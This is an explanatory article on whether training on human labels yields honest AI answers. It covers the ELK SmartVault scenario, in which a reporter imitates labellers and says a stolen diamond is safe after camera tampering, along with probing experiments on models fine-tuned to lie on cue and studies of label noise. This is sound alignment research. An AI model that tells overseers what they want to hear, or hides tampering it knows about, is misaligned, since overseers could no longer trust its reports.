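# Does training a model to match human-labelled answers produce the behaviour people intend? The size, variety and accuracy of the data

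## What is the training method, and what would it mean for it to work?

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of written rules. People collect inputs, attach to each one the output they want, called the label, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. In AI safety, people who want truthful answers from an AI system can gather questions they know how to answer, label them, and train the system to give the same answers. It is an open problem whether such a system will also answer truthfully when nobody could have written the label. This depends largely on how many labelled questions there are, how varied they are, and how many of the labels are true.

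### From labelled questions to a trained model

Training usually begins with a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Such a model holds a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces an early example in which a user told a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model replied with a similar request, about the theory of gravity. This reply is a plausible continuation of the text, which is all that pretraining trains a model to produce.

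The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on questions paired with correct answers. The model reads a question and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to each possible answer. The loss is a number that increases as the probability of the labelled answer decreases. Gradient descent then changes each of the model's internal parameters slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Suppose the question is "Is the door open?", the label is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6. After the update, that probability is slightly higher, and the model's answers to similar questions shift too. The developer repeats this over the whole dataset, typically several times, then freezes the parameters and gives the model new questions.

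Jurafsky and Martin report that 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 question-and-answer pairs by hand for part of a collection called Aya. That is slow and expensive, so developers more often convert existing datasets or have language models help write the examples. To test how a model does on new tasks, researchers withhold whole groups of similar tasks from training. Withholding a single dataset would prove little if others covered the same task. One large collection, for example, contains 25 datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

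The loss compares the model's answer only with the label, not with the facts. If the label is false, training pushes the model towards the false answer as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the true one.

Few developers now rely on supervised fine-tuning alone. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025, revised November 2026) describes it as the first of three kinds of training that follow pretraining, and as mainly a way to teach format and the basics of following instructions. The second is preference tuning, which fits the model to people's judgements about which responses are better, and the third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The question about labels also applies to preference tuning, because it too learns from human judgement. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes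 for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that training on human labels and feedback can produce models that imitate human mistakes or make false claims that people rate highly. They think the problem may get worse as models take on work that people are less able to judge.

### The naive training strategy and the SmartVault

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to do a job, such as trading shares, and also to answer questions about what is going on in the world. For the second part, the developer picks questions that people can answer reliably, collects their answers, and fine-tunes on them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the naive training strategy in 2021. He hoped the training would carry over to questions that people can't answer reliably. For example, if the system buys a share because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked,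 even if no human analyst saw it coming.

In an essay from the same year, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he sorted questions by how well people can check the answers. People can answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On a third kind, even careful people make mistakes, but a very thorough analysis catches them. People never get the fourth kind right. Training can cover the first three kinds, and the strategy works if that training also leads the model to answer the fourth kind honestly.

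The standard illustration is an imaginary building called the SmartVault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it as a security system with many sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. Operating the parts is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The AI system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People look at forecast footage and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict those judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage people would approve of.

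Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat every sensor. They also think a world where people keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI system is needlessly dangerous.

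The developer would rather ask the system what happened. A predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a hacked camera must somehow take the hacking into account, since the picture no longer depends on what is in the room. The predictor "knows" about the hack in the limited sense that it uses this fact to make its forecast. To get at this knowledge, the developer adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language.

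The reporter's training data comes from scenes in which a weak AI system runs the vault. People can follow everything a weak system does, and if it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough for them to notice. The training distribution is the range of these scenes and questions about them from which the examples are drawn, and how often each kind occurs. After training, the reporter has to answer questions about the plans of a much stronger system, and some of those plans are unlike anything in the training distribution.

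### Two ways to answer the same question

The developer wants the model to follow the *intended policy*, which is to answer from what the model itself has learned about the world. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms, such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The intended policy finds where the diamond is according to the predictor and converts that position into the description a person would use.

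The developer might instead get the *imitating policy*, which answers by predicting what the human labeller would say. It takes from the predictor only what a person would have seen (the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage) and works out what a person would conclude from them. The answers to "Is the diamond still there?" are as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Intended policy | Imitating policy |
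|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The hacked camera is the important case, but the developer cannot add it to the training data with the correct label, because the people writing the labels would see a diamond and write "yes".

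The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest the center held in early 2022, includes a variation that shows exactly when the intended and imitating policies start to give different answers. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt it rises between two frames, so the footage contains no trace of it. The world is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, and the intended policy gives nearly the same answer for both. The imitating policy reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

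Both policies go by several names. Christiano and colleagues call the intended policy the "direct translator", and sometimes the "honest reporter" or "intended translator". They call the imitating policy the "human simulator". Christiano's earlier term for the imitating policy was the "instrumental policy", which he described in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* as learning to "tell humans what they want to hear". That term is a little broader, since it covers any system that gives whatever answer earns the lowest loss. When the loss measures agreement with human labels, that answer is the one the labeller would give. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prefer "evaluation simulator" in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because whatever marks the answers need not be a person.

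### What counts as success

The intended policy can still give wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is giving the answer the model considers most probable. Their example is a system that reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded, the system can only infer the answer from the other measurements. It may infer wrongly and still be honest. They prove that, in suitable environments, a system with enough capability and enough information gives honest answers that are also true.

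Christiano and colleagues count a mistake against a training strategy, including the naive one, only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information that makes it wrong. This excludes disputes over vague words. A case meets all three conditions if the predictor forecasts convincing footage because a fake will replace the diamond, but the reporter answers that the diamond never left.

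This standard is hard to apply because a model following either policy could score highly on labelled questions, and nobody knows the correct answers to the questions that matter most. Experimenters get round this by withholding answers that they do have. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed taking a model that had learned English and French by predicting text, and training it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words. Bilingual speakers would then mark its answers to questions about tone, which it had not been trained to answer. The model must have learned something about tone in order to predict French sentences, so poor answers would suggest that it was failing to report what it had learned. Canavan and colleagues use a similar design, in which the correct labels for the hard questions are used only to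 mark the results. How well such experiments represent questions beyond human ability is debatable, because people can answer the questions used in them.

### Grounds for hope and for doubt

The hopeful argument is that the predictor already had to understand the situation to forecast the footage, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The imitating policy looks roundabout by comparison, because it has to represent how a person watches a video and draws conclusions from it.

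But the labels come from people, and a policy that predicts people's answers reproduces the process that made the labels. This gives it an advantage over the intended policy when labellers make *systematic errors*, which a model can predict from the question because people tend to get that kind of question wrong. Neither policy can anticipate *random errors*, which are mistakes that nobody could predict from the question, such as a slip of the finger. If labellers always mistake a good glass copy for the diamond, the imitating policy matches their label every time, while the intended policy gives the true answer and incurs a higher loss.

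The intended policy can also be criticised as roundabout. A system that works among people has to predict their behaviour anyway, and it could reuse that machinery to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if the developer trains the predictor and the reporter together. Translation into human terms, by contrast, may need machinery that the system does not yet have, and it may need more of it the more the system's internal picture of the world differs from the human one.

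Even flawless labels may not determine which policy the model learns, because both policies can fit them equally well. The outcome then depends on *inductive bias*, a learning procedure's tendency to favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. A person who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 shows such a bias, because countless other rules fit the same three numbers. The hopeful and doubtful arguments both rest on guesses about the inductive bias of gradient descent, and reasoning about an imaginary vault cannot show which guess is right.

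Developers have more direct control over the data than over inductive bias. Dataset size may matter because each additional label can rule out some policies that fitted the earlier ones. Variety may matter because the data can distinguish the intended policy from the imitating policy only on questions where their answers differ, and a narrow dataset may contain no such questions. Accuracy may matter because every systematic error in the labels lowers the imitating policy's loss relative to the intended policy's.

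## If every label is correct, can the model still learn the wrong thing?

Suppose the SmartVault's training set contains no false labels. The intended and imitating policies then incur the same loss, so something other than the labels determines which one the model learns.

### Two pictures of the same vault

Christiano and colleagues make this argument with a simplified account of how the predictor and the labeller reason. Each reasons with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. An arrow from the robber's movements to the diamond's location means that the location depends on what the robber does. Given the values of some variables, the network yields probabilities for the rest.

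The predictor's network has variables for the actions, the footage so far and the footage to come, along with other variables. To forecast, the predictor fills in the actions and the footage so far, computes the probabilities of everything else, and reads off the footage to come. Any tampering that affects the footage must be represented in the other variables.

The labeller's network consists of human concepts. The labeller sees the actions and the whole video, works out what probably happened, and reads the answer off the variables the question is about.

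The intended policy translates from the predictor's network to the labeller's, while the imitating policy runs the labeller's network on the actions and the video. Christiano expressed the difference in a pair of formulas in 2021. Let q be the question and v the evidence a person sees. P(s | v) is the probability that the person gives to s, a possible course of events in human terms. P′(s′ | v) is the predictor's probability for s′, a course of events in its own terms. Then:

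intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | v)))

imitating answer = Answer(q, P(s | v))

"Answer" is the step of answering a question once the probabilities are known, and c translates the predictor's terms into human ones. The imitating formula has no c but needs a description of how a person interprets evidence.

When the thief carries the diamond off in plain view, the predictor's variables represent an empty space above the pedestal, and c translates this as "the diamond is gone". The imitating policy reaches the same conclusion by applying the labeller's reasoning to a video of an empty pedestal. Both answers match the label, so both policies incur the same loss. The same is true of every other scene that the labeller understands correctly. The policies would answer differently only on a scene that fools the labeller, and this training set has none, so their total losses are equal.

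Many other rules fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues give the example of answering correctly unless the year is 2022, and saying "banana" if it is. They set such rules aside because ordinary methods for discouraging needless complexity should remove them. The imitating policy is harder to dismiss because it describes the process that produced the labels.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real AI system reasons purely with a tidy network of this kind. But they wanted a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected any strategy with even one possible failure. They also thought it would be strange for a strategy to succeed with a messy predictor and fail with a tidy one. Their argument shows that correct labels do not guarantee the intended policy, but not how often training would produce the imitating one.

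### Which policy is cheaper to learn?

When two policies have equal loss, which one the model learns depends on inductive bias. A common simplification is to assume that training favours the policy with the shorter description, measured in bits. Under this assumption, each extra bit halves the weight a policy has before training on any data.

In 2021 Christiano used invented numbers to illustrate what this might mean. Suppose the system's model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Both policies need this model, so those bits cancel out when the two are compared. Turning the model into answers takes another 10,000 bits for the intended policy but only 1,000 for the imitating one. The 9,000-bit difference is about one part in a hundred million of the total, yet a learner that strictly followed the halving rule would favour imitation by a factor of 2 to the power of 9,000. Gradient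 descent does not strictly follow that rule, so the example shows only the direction of a possible bias, not its strength.

Imitating the labeller is simple in this example because the world model already covers people, so the policy only has to use the part that predicts what the labeller would write down. The intended policy needs its own rules for connecting words such as "diamond", "room" and "stolen" to the system's internal variables. In a sense these rules repeat information the system already has, since its world model includes people who know what the words mean.

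Christiano suggested a way to save the extra bits that this repetition uses. Suppose the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. The learner first specifies half of the world model and the answering parts of both policies, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half, including all the facts about people, on the condition that the two policies agree on a set of carefully labelled questions. Most imaginable people would not use English correctly, so the condition rules out most ways of filling in the second half. If only one in 2^10,000 of those ways meets the condition, the second half takes 10,000 fewer bits, or N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as the imitating policy needed by itself.

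At best, this would remove imitation's advantage without giving the intended policy one. Christiano doubted that the specifics would hold up, and soon described a case that the method did not seem to handle, in which the translation c is more complicated than the labeller's entire picture of the world. Imitation is then the shorter policy even if the predictor has no information about people to reuse. Christiano and colleagues concentrated on this case in their report. They reasoned that if a method only stopped the reporter from borrowing the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still model people from scratch.

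### Penalising complexity

A developer who distrusts the inductive bias of gradient descent can try to change it by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = loss on the labels + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the labels are perfect, both policies have the same loss, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total.

An obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity. This could mean penalising the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which discourages large values, or stopping the training early. At first sight this should favour translation, the intended policy, because translation only has to locate each concept inside the predictor, while imitation requires the labeller's whole network of concepts and relationships. A developer could increase the advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such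 as where the diamond is. Translation would then need only a few concepts, while imitation would still need most of the network.

However, the predictor's network can grow while the labeller's stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor works with solid objects, but it gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then physical fields. At some point it becomes longer than the labeller's network, and the complexity penalty begins to favour imitating the labeller. They concede that this example is not very realistic and that physics does not have endless layers, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

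They also work through a case in the Game of Life, a toy world in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor keeps track of every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, the intended policy must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of that pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells. The imitating policy stores how the objects behave, which takes fewer extra bits as the objects get larger. With large enough objects, the imitating policy is simpler. It is also faster, because the intended policy has to check the pattern cell by cell.

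### Penalising computation time

The developer could instead penalise the reporter for taking longer to answer. Imitation seems slow because it has to work out what the labeller would conclude about the whole scene before answering even one question, whereas translation might only need to look something up.

A huge predictor causes difficulty here as well. If its network has ten trillion variables, answering almost any question might require reading a great many of them. But this time the intended policy has an advantage that could grow with the predictor. It can translate what the predictor has already computed about what happened, while an imitating policy that starts again from the video has to repeat some of that work.

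In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the labeller's reasoning on the training set is easy to reproduce. Imitation then takes a fixed amount of time, and translation becomes slower than imitation if the predictor is large enough. To avoid this, the developer would need questions that are hard to work out from the footage but easy to look up in the predictor. A hard question gives translation no advantage if the predictor hasn't worked out the answer. For example, if the footage shows an encrypted message, recovering the original text may be practically impossible, but the predictor probably hasn't done it either.

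They could not rule out a cleverly designed dataset that would make translation the faster option, and they wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones. Translation might not need to be the fastest option by itself. If the fastest reporter used it as one of several shortcuts, people might be able to extract that component and use it alone.

One refinement penalises reporters for relying on anything the predictor computes late, because imitation depends on the predicted video, which comes last. However, what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the facts are. For example, a robber might rig the camera first and then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that the person will see nothing wrong. If it answers at that point, it reports that the diamond is safe, although the robber may be about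 to steal it.

### Checking answers against each other

Comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes may reveal imitation that no single answer reveals. Christiano and colleagues suppose that some of the SmartVault's plans repeatedly access one location in a computer's memory, which tends to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

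A person notices the memory access but does not see why it matters. When the diamond looks safe, the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, and has no reason to think both occurred. The imitating policy therefore gives each a probability of 25%, but gives only 0.5% to both occurring together. If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be about 6%. The intended policy's answers show no such pattern, because the two events are independent in the predictor's network. A penalty on such suspicious correlations would count against imitation.

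A more elaborate imitating policy could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a trick always exists and might sometimes take little computation, but they considered their argument far from conclusive.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together. The intended policy gives consistent answers because the predictor's own variables are linked in the right way, while the imitating policy does so because the reporter searches for a story that fits the video. The researchers could not yet define a "reason" precisely enough to build a penalty from it. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for every possible predictor.

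### Could a model start honest and stay honest?

Many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a different reason. They expect a system to become honest early in training, while it is still simple, and to remain honest because that takes a smaller update than switching to imitation. Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed a method based on this idea, in which the developer trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. The developer penalizes the difference between one reporter and the next rather than the size of any single reporter.

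The center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of forecasting, with no intermediate stages. In the Game of Life, it might at first track individual cells and later also track whole objects. The new method may contribute only slightly to the forecasts at first, but the reporter needs a complete translation for it straight away. If imitation is shorter than a translation, the reporter may use imitation for this part and keep translating the rest. It would then follow the intended policy on some questions and the imitating policy on others, depending on how the predictor happened to store the relevant information.

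Contestants also proposed penalising abrupt changes in the reporter's answers, which would catch an imitating policy when the robber's screen becomes too fast for the camera. This works only if similar situations have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes the situation it describes.

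These replies are limited as evidence because each describes a predictor for which a method would fail without showing that gradient descent tends to produce such predictors.

### Learning about the subject or about the labeller

Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization" distinguishes between two things a system can learn to model from labelled examples, the subject of the labels and the labeller. Someone who studies a teacher's collection of labelled mushrooms may learn what makes a mushroom poisonous or how to predict what the teacher would say. The difference matters only for mushrooms that the teacher would get wrong.

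Put this way, the intended policy seems less unusual, because most people would expect the system to learn about mushrooms. The bit counts in Christiano's later example are for a system that already has a detailed model of people. A system trained only on mushrooms has no such model, although a language model trained on human writing does.

Christiano has given rough odds on the broader question of whether AI systems will generalise as people intend, such as by being genuinely friendly. He has told pessimists that the chance is at least 25% or 50% if people really try, and optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%. One of his reference points is animal breeding, where he thinks producing a reliably friendly animal is plausible but difficult.

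### How easily can people read the truth out of a model?

All the arguments for imitation depend on c being long or slow to compute. Researchers can examine this directly in existing models. Christiano and colleagues note that if one neuron in a network represented whether the diamond was in the room, a developer could find it and read off the answer. They consider the problem hard when a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal activity.

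Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give false answers on cue and tested whether the truth could still be detected inside them. They made 12 sets of true-or-false questions and fine-tuned eight language models separately on each, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt included the name Alice, but contained a systematic error when it included the name Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as right if its first digit was one too high.

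The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes were linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The researchers trained them on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob".

This is a small-scale version of the tie between the two policies. The true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same with Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either, but they differ with Bob's. Probes on the middle layers usually still detected the true answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. Probes on later layers sometimes detected the model's answer instead.

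Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The same method then scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's.

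The results varied a lot. On one set of science questions, the best method overall recovered only 40% of the gap in the harder test. Correct labels also helped. Contrast-consistent search, which mostly does without labels, looks for a pattern that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. It recovered 54% of the gap on average when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they fitted it to Alice's and Bob's questions together.

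This is evidence against the idea that extracting the truth from a model always requires a long translation. A linear probe is a very short one, and in a separate baseline, a slight majority of randomly chosen probes also tracked the truth more than the model's output. But the set-up was favourable, because fine-tuning had taught each model to give true answers to Alice's prompts, which made representing the truth useful, and because Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A linear probe is also too simple to reconstruct a labeller's reasoning, but a whole model could learn to do so during fine-tuning. Even a probe could go wrong if the model already contained a signal for "a person would think the diamond is there".

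Later work has mostly supported the finding that models hold information they do not state but that researchers can extract. *Split Personality Training* (2026) treats this as an established result and also cites work by Marks and Tegmark showing that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) went beyond true-or-false questions in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered the word with methods that treat the model as a black box and with largely automated methods that examine its internal activity.

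Cywiński and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept and call for tests on more complex models. A secret word is also easy to look for, because it is already in the model's vocabulary and anyone can recognise it. Neither a secret word nor Bob's arithmetic is an example of Christiano and colleagues' hard case, in which the model stores a fact in a form with no short equivalent in human terms.

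## What do mistakes in the labels teach the model?

With perfect labels, the intended and imitating policies would have equal loss, but real labels contain mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) cites studies estimating that 1% to 5% of the labels in common datasets are wrong, and in some cases as many as 20%. The effect of these mistakes depends heavily on whether a model can predict them.

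### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose a large number of people label the same question. Let p(y) be the share of them who give the answer y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The loss on a single label is −log₂ q(y), measured in bits. Its average over all the labellers is known as the cross-entropy:

expected loss = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) splits this into two parts:

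expected loss = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

The first part is the entropy of the labels, which measures how much the labellers disagree and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labellers'.

The divergence is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = q(y) / p(y), multiply both sides by p(y), and add up over the answers that people give, the right-hand side becomes Σ q(y) − Σ p(y). This is at most zero, because the p(y) add up to 1 and the q(y) add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed, apart from a constant factor. So the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

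The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the labellers' answers. The true answer does not appear in the formula.

Suppose 80% of labellers say that a certain diamond is real and 20% say it is fake. Training on these labels pulls the model towards giving "real" a probability of 80%, whether or not the diamond is real, because that gives the lowest expected loss, 0.72 bits. If the diamond is fake and the model gives "fake" a probability of 99%, its expected loss is 5.32 bits. If the diamond is real and the model gives "real" a probability of 99%, its expected loss is 1.34 bits.

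This result applies to the minimum of the loss, but a real model may stop well short of that minimum because its capacity, data and training time are limited.

### Which errors cancel out

Developers often use only the model's most probable answer. In the example this is "real", which is correct if most labellers were correct. So a model can learn from many wrong labels and still answer correctly, as long as the true answer is the most common label for each question.

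Random errors usually leave it the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider questions with K possible answers. Labellers go wrong with probability α, and when they do, each of the wrong answers is equally likely. For any answer,

probability of the label = α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) × probability that the answer is true

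If the expression in brackets is positive, the noise does not change the ranking of the answers by probability. The expression is positive when α is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 90% for questions with ten possible answers. At this threshold, all labels are equally likely and carry no information.

Priebe and colleagues prove that below this threshold, noisy labels are eventually as good as clean ones. The proof covers any network whose estimates converge on the true label probabilities as the dataset grows. In the limit, such a network reaches the lowest error rate any method could achieve, even if nobody knows α. The theorem does not establish how much data this takes.

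The guarantee weakens when the error rate depends on the true answer, for example if labellers miss fakes more often than they reject real diamonds. If labellers mislabel 30% of cases with one true answer and 10% with the other on a yes-or-no question, the model's error rate could be twice the lowest achievable rate, according to a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote. This doubling matters little when the question makes the answer clear, because the lowest achievable rate is then close to zero. Priebe and colleagues leave errors that depend on the particular question to future work.

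Systematic errors are of this last kind. If nine labellers in ten mistake a good glass copy for the diamond, most labels for such copies are wrong. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

### How many errors outweigh an inductive bias?

Christiano's 9,000-bit difference in length between the two policies favoured imitation. Suppose instead that inductive bias favours the intended policy by 9,000 bits, and that people make predictable mistakes on 1% of yes-or-no questions. Each policy assigns 99% probability to its top answer. Their losses on a single question, in bits, are as follows.

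| The label | Imitating policy | Intended policy | Advantage to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Wrong because of a random error | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| Wrong because of a systematic error | 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.63 |

Only the systematic errors distinguish the policies. Each one favours imitation by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.63 bits. Dividing 9,000 bits by 6.63 gives about 1,360 errors. At one error per hundred questions, a dataset of about 136,000 examples contains that many.

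An idealised learner that follows the halving rule halves a policy's weight for each extra bit of description or loss. The relative weights of the two policies shift abruptly as errors accumulate. After 1,300 errors, the intended policy still has about 2 to the power of 380 times the weight of imitation, but after 1,400, imitation has about 2 to the power of 280 times the weight of the intended policy.

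Christiano and colleagues wrote that training would favour the human simulator if the labeller "ever makes a mistake". That is correct when nothing else separates the human simulator from the intended policy. If training has an inductive bias towards the intended policy, it takes more than one mistake to outweigh that bias. But the bias is fixed, while the number of mistakes grows with the dataset.

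The number of errors needed to outweigh the bias depends on how confident the policies are. If both give their preferred answer a probability of 90% instead of 99%, each error counts for only 3.17 bits, and about 2,840 errors are needed.

Mistakes can favour imitation even when most labellers are right. Suppose 30% of people get one kind of question wrong. A policy that imitates them, giving the wrong answer 30% of the time, has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, while an intended policy that is 99% sure of the truth has an expected loss of 2.00 bits. Both policies give the correct answer the highest probability, so an accuracy test that scores only the most probable answer would show no difference between them. The intended policy could reduce its loss on these questions by being less confident about everything, but it would then lose more on the questions that people answer correctly.

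The example also leaves out a third option, the intended policy with a few exceptions. If the labellers' only systematic mistake is to accept glass copies, the model could learn to call glass copies real and answer everything else truthfully. Suppose this exception takes 100 bits to describe. Including it makes the total description shorter after 16 errors, far fewer than imitation needs. Imitation becomes the shortest option only when people make many different kinds of mistake. At 100 bits each, it would take 90 kinds for the exceptions to add up to the 9,000 bits.

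The difference matters for safety. A model that has learned an exception for glass copies will repeat that mistake but may still report a hacked camera, whereas a model that has learned to imitate the labeller will get both wrong. Training on these labels could produce either model, and which one it produces is an empirical question.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

The best-known evidence that wrong labels do little harm comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) still recognised 91% of new digits with 100 random labels per correct one, the highest ratio they tested. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten categories, a larger network scored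 over 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

This was possible because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. A random label is correct one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels for a given digit were correct, while each of the nine wrong labels made up about 9.9%. The network needed enough data to detect such a small difference. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, but 10,000 when there were fifty.

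In a second experiment, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, including those that a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy stayed about as high as it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would if the network picked between them at random.

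These errors depended on which digit an image showed, but not on how the digit was written. Human labellers make a different kind of mistake, such as reading a carelessly written 7 as a 1. The wrong label may then be the most common one for that image, a case Rolnick and colleagues did not test.

Fine-tuned language models also tolerate some random errors, though less than the theorem might suggest. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests in which researchers reversed a share of the labels on positive and negative reviews. The three models had the following accuracy.

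| Model | No labels reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

These error rates are all below the 50% threshold, so with unlimited data the errors should do no lasting harm. But with 40% of labels reversed, Qwen2 scored not far above chance. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels reversed than with none, which suggests that a difference of a few points may be random variation between training runs. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews themselves made almost no difference.

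Chong and colleagues tested the effect of real human labelling mistakes. They used a collection of tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and crowd workers had later labelled the same words. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with the crowd workers' wrong ones and fine-tuned a language model called DeBERTa on the result. For comparison, they trained it on labels with artificial errors, which were either completely random or depended only on the correct part of speech.

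Chong and colleagues scored each model twice, once against test labels with the same kind of errors as the training labels and once against the experts' labels, which showed its true accuracy. Artificial errors hardly reduced true accuracy. With the more realistic human errors, true accuracy fell steadily as the number of errors grew, while accuracy measured against the flawed test labels appeared to rise. They explain that human errors are related to the text, so a model can learn the features that mislead people.

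This is what we would expect from the cross-entropy argument. As the model learned to reproduce the crowd's mistakes, it matched the crowd's labels better and the truth less well. A developer with only the crowd's labels would have seen an improvement. But the experiment does not show whether the model learned anything about crowd workers in general. It may only have learned that certain words get certain wrong labels, which would be closer to learning the intended policy with some exceptions.

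Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label errors but became substantially less accurate when the errors were realistic and depended on the text.

### Language models that see both answers

A language model's pretraining text also contains contradictory answers to the same question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version, while in another all those for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

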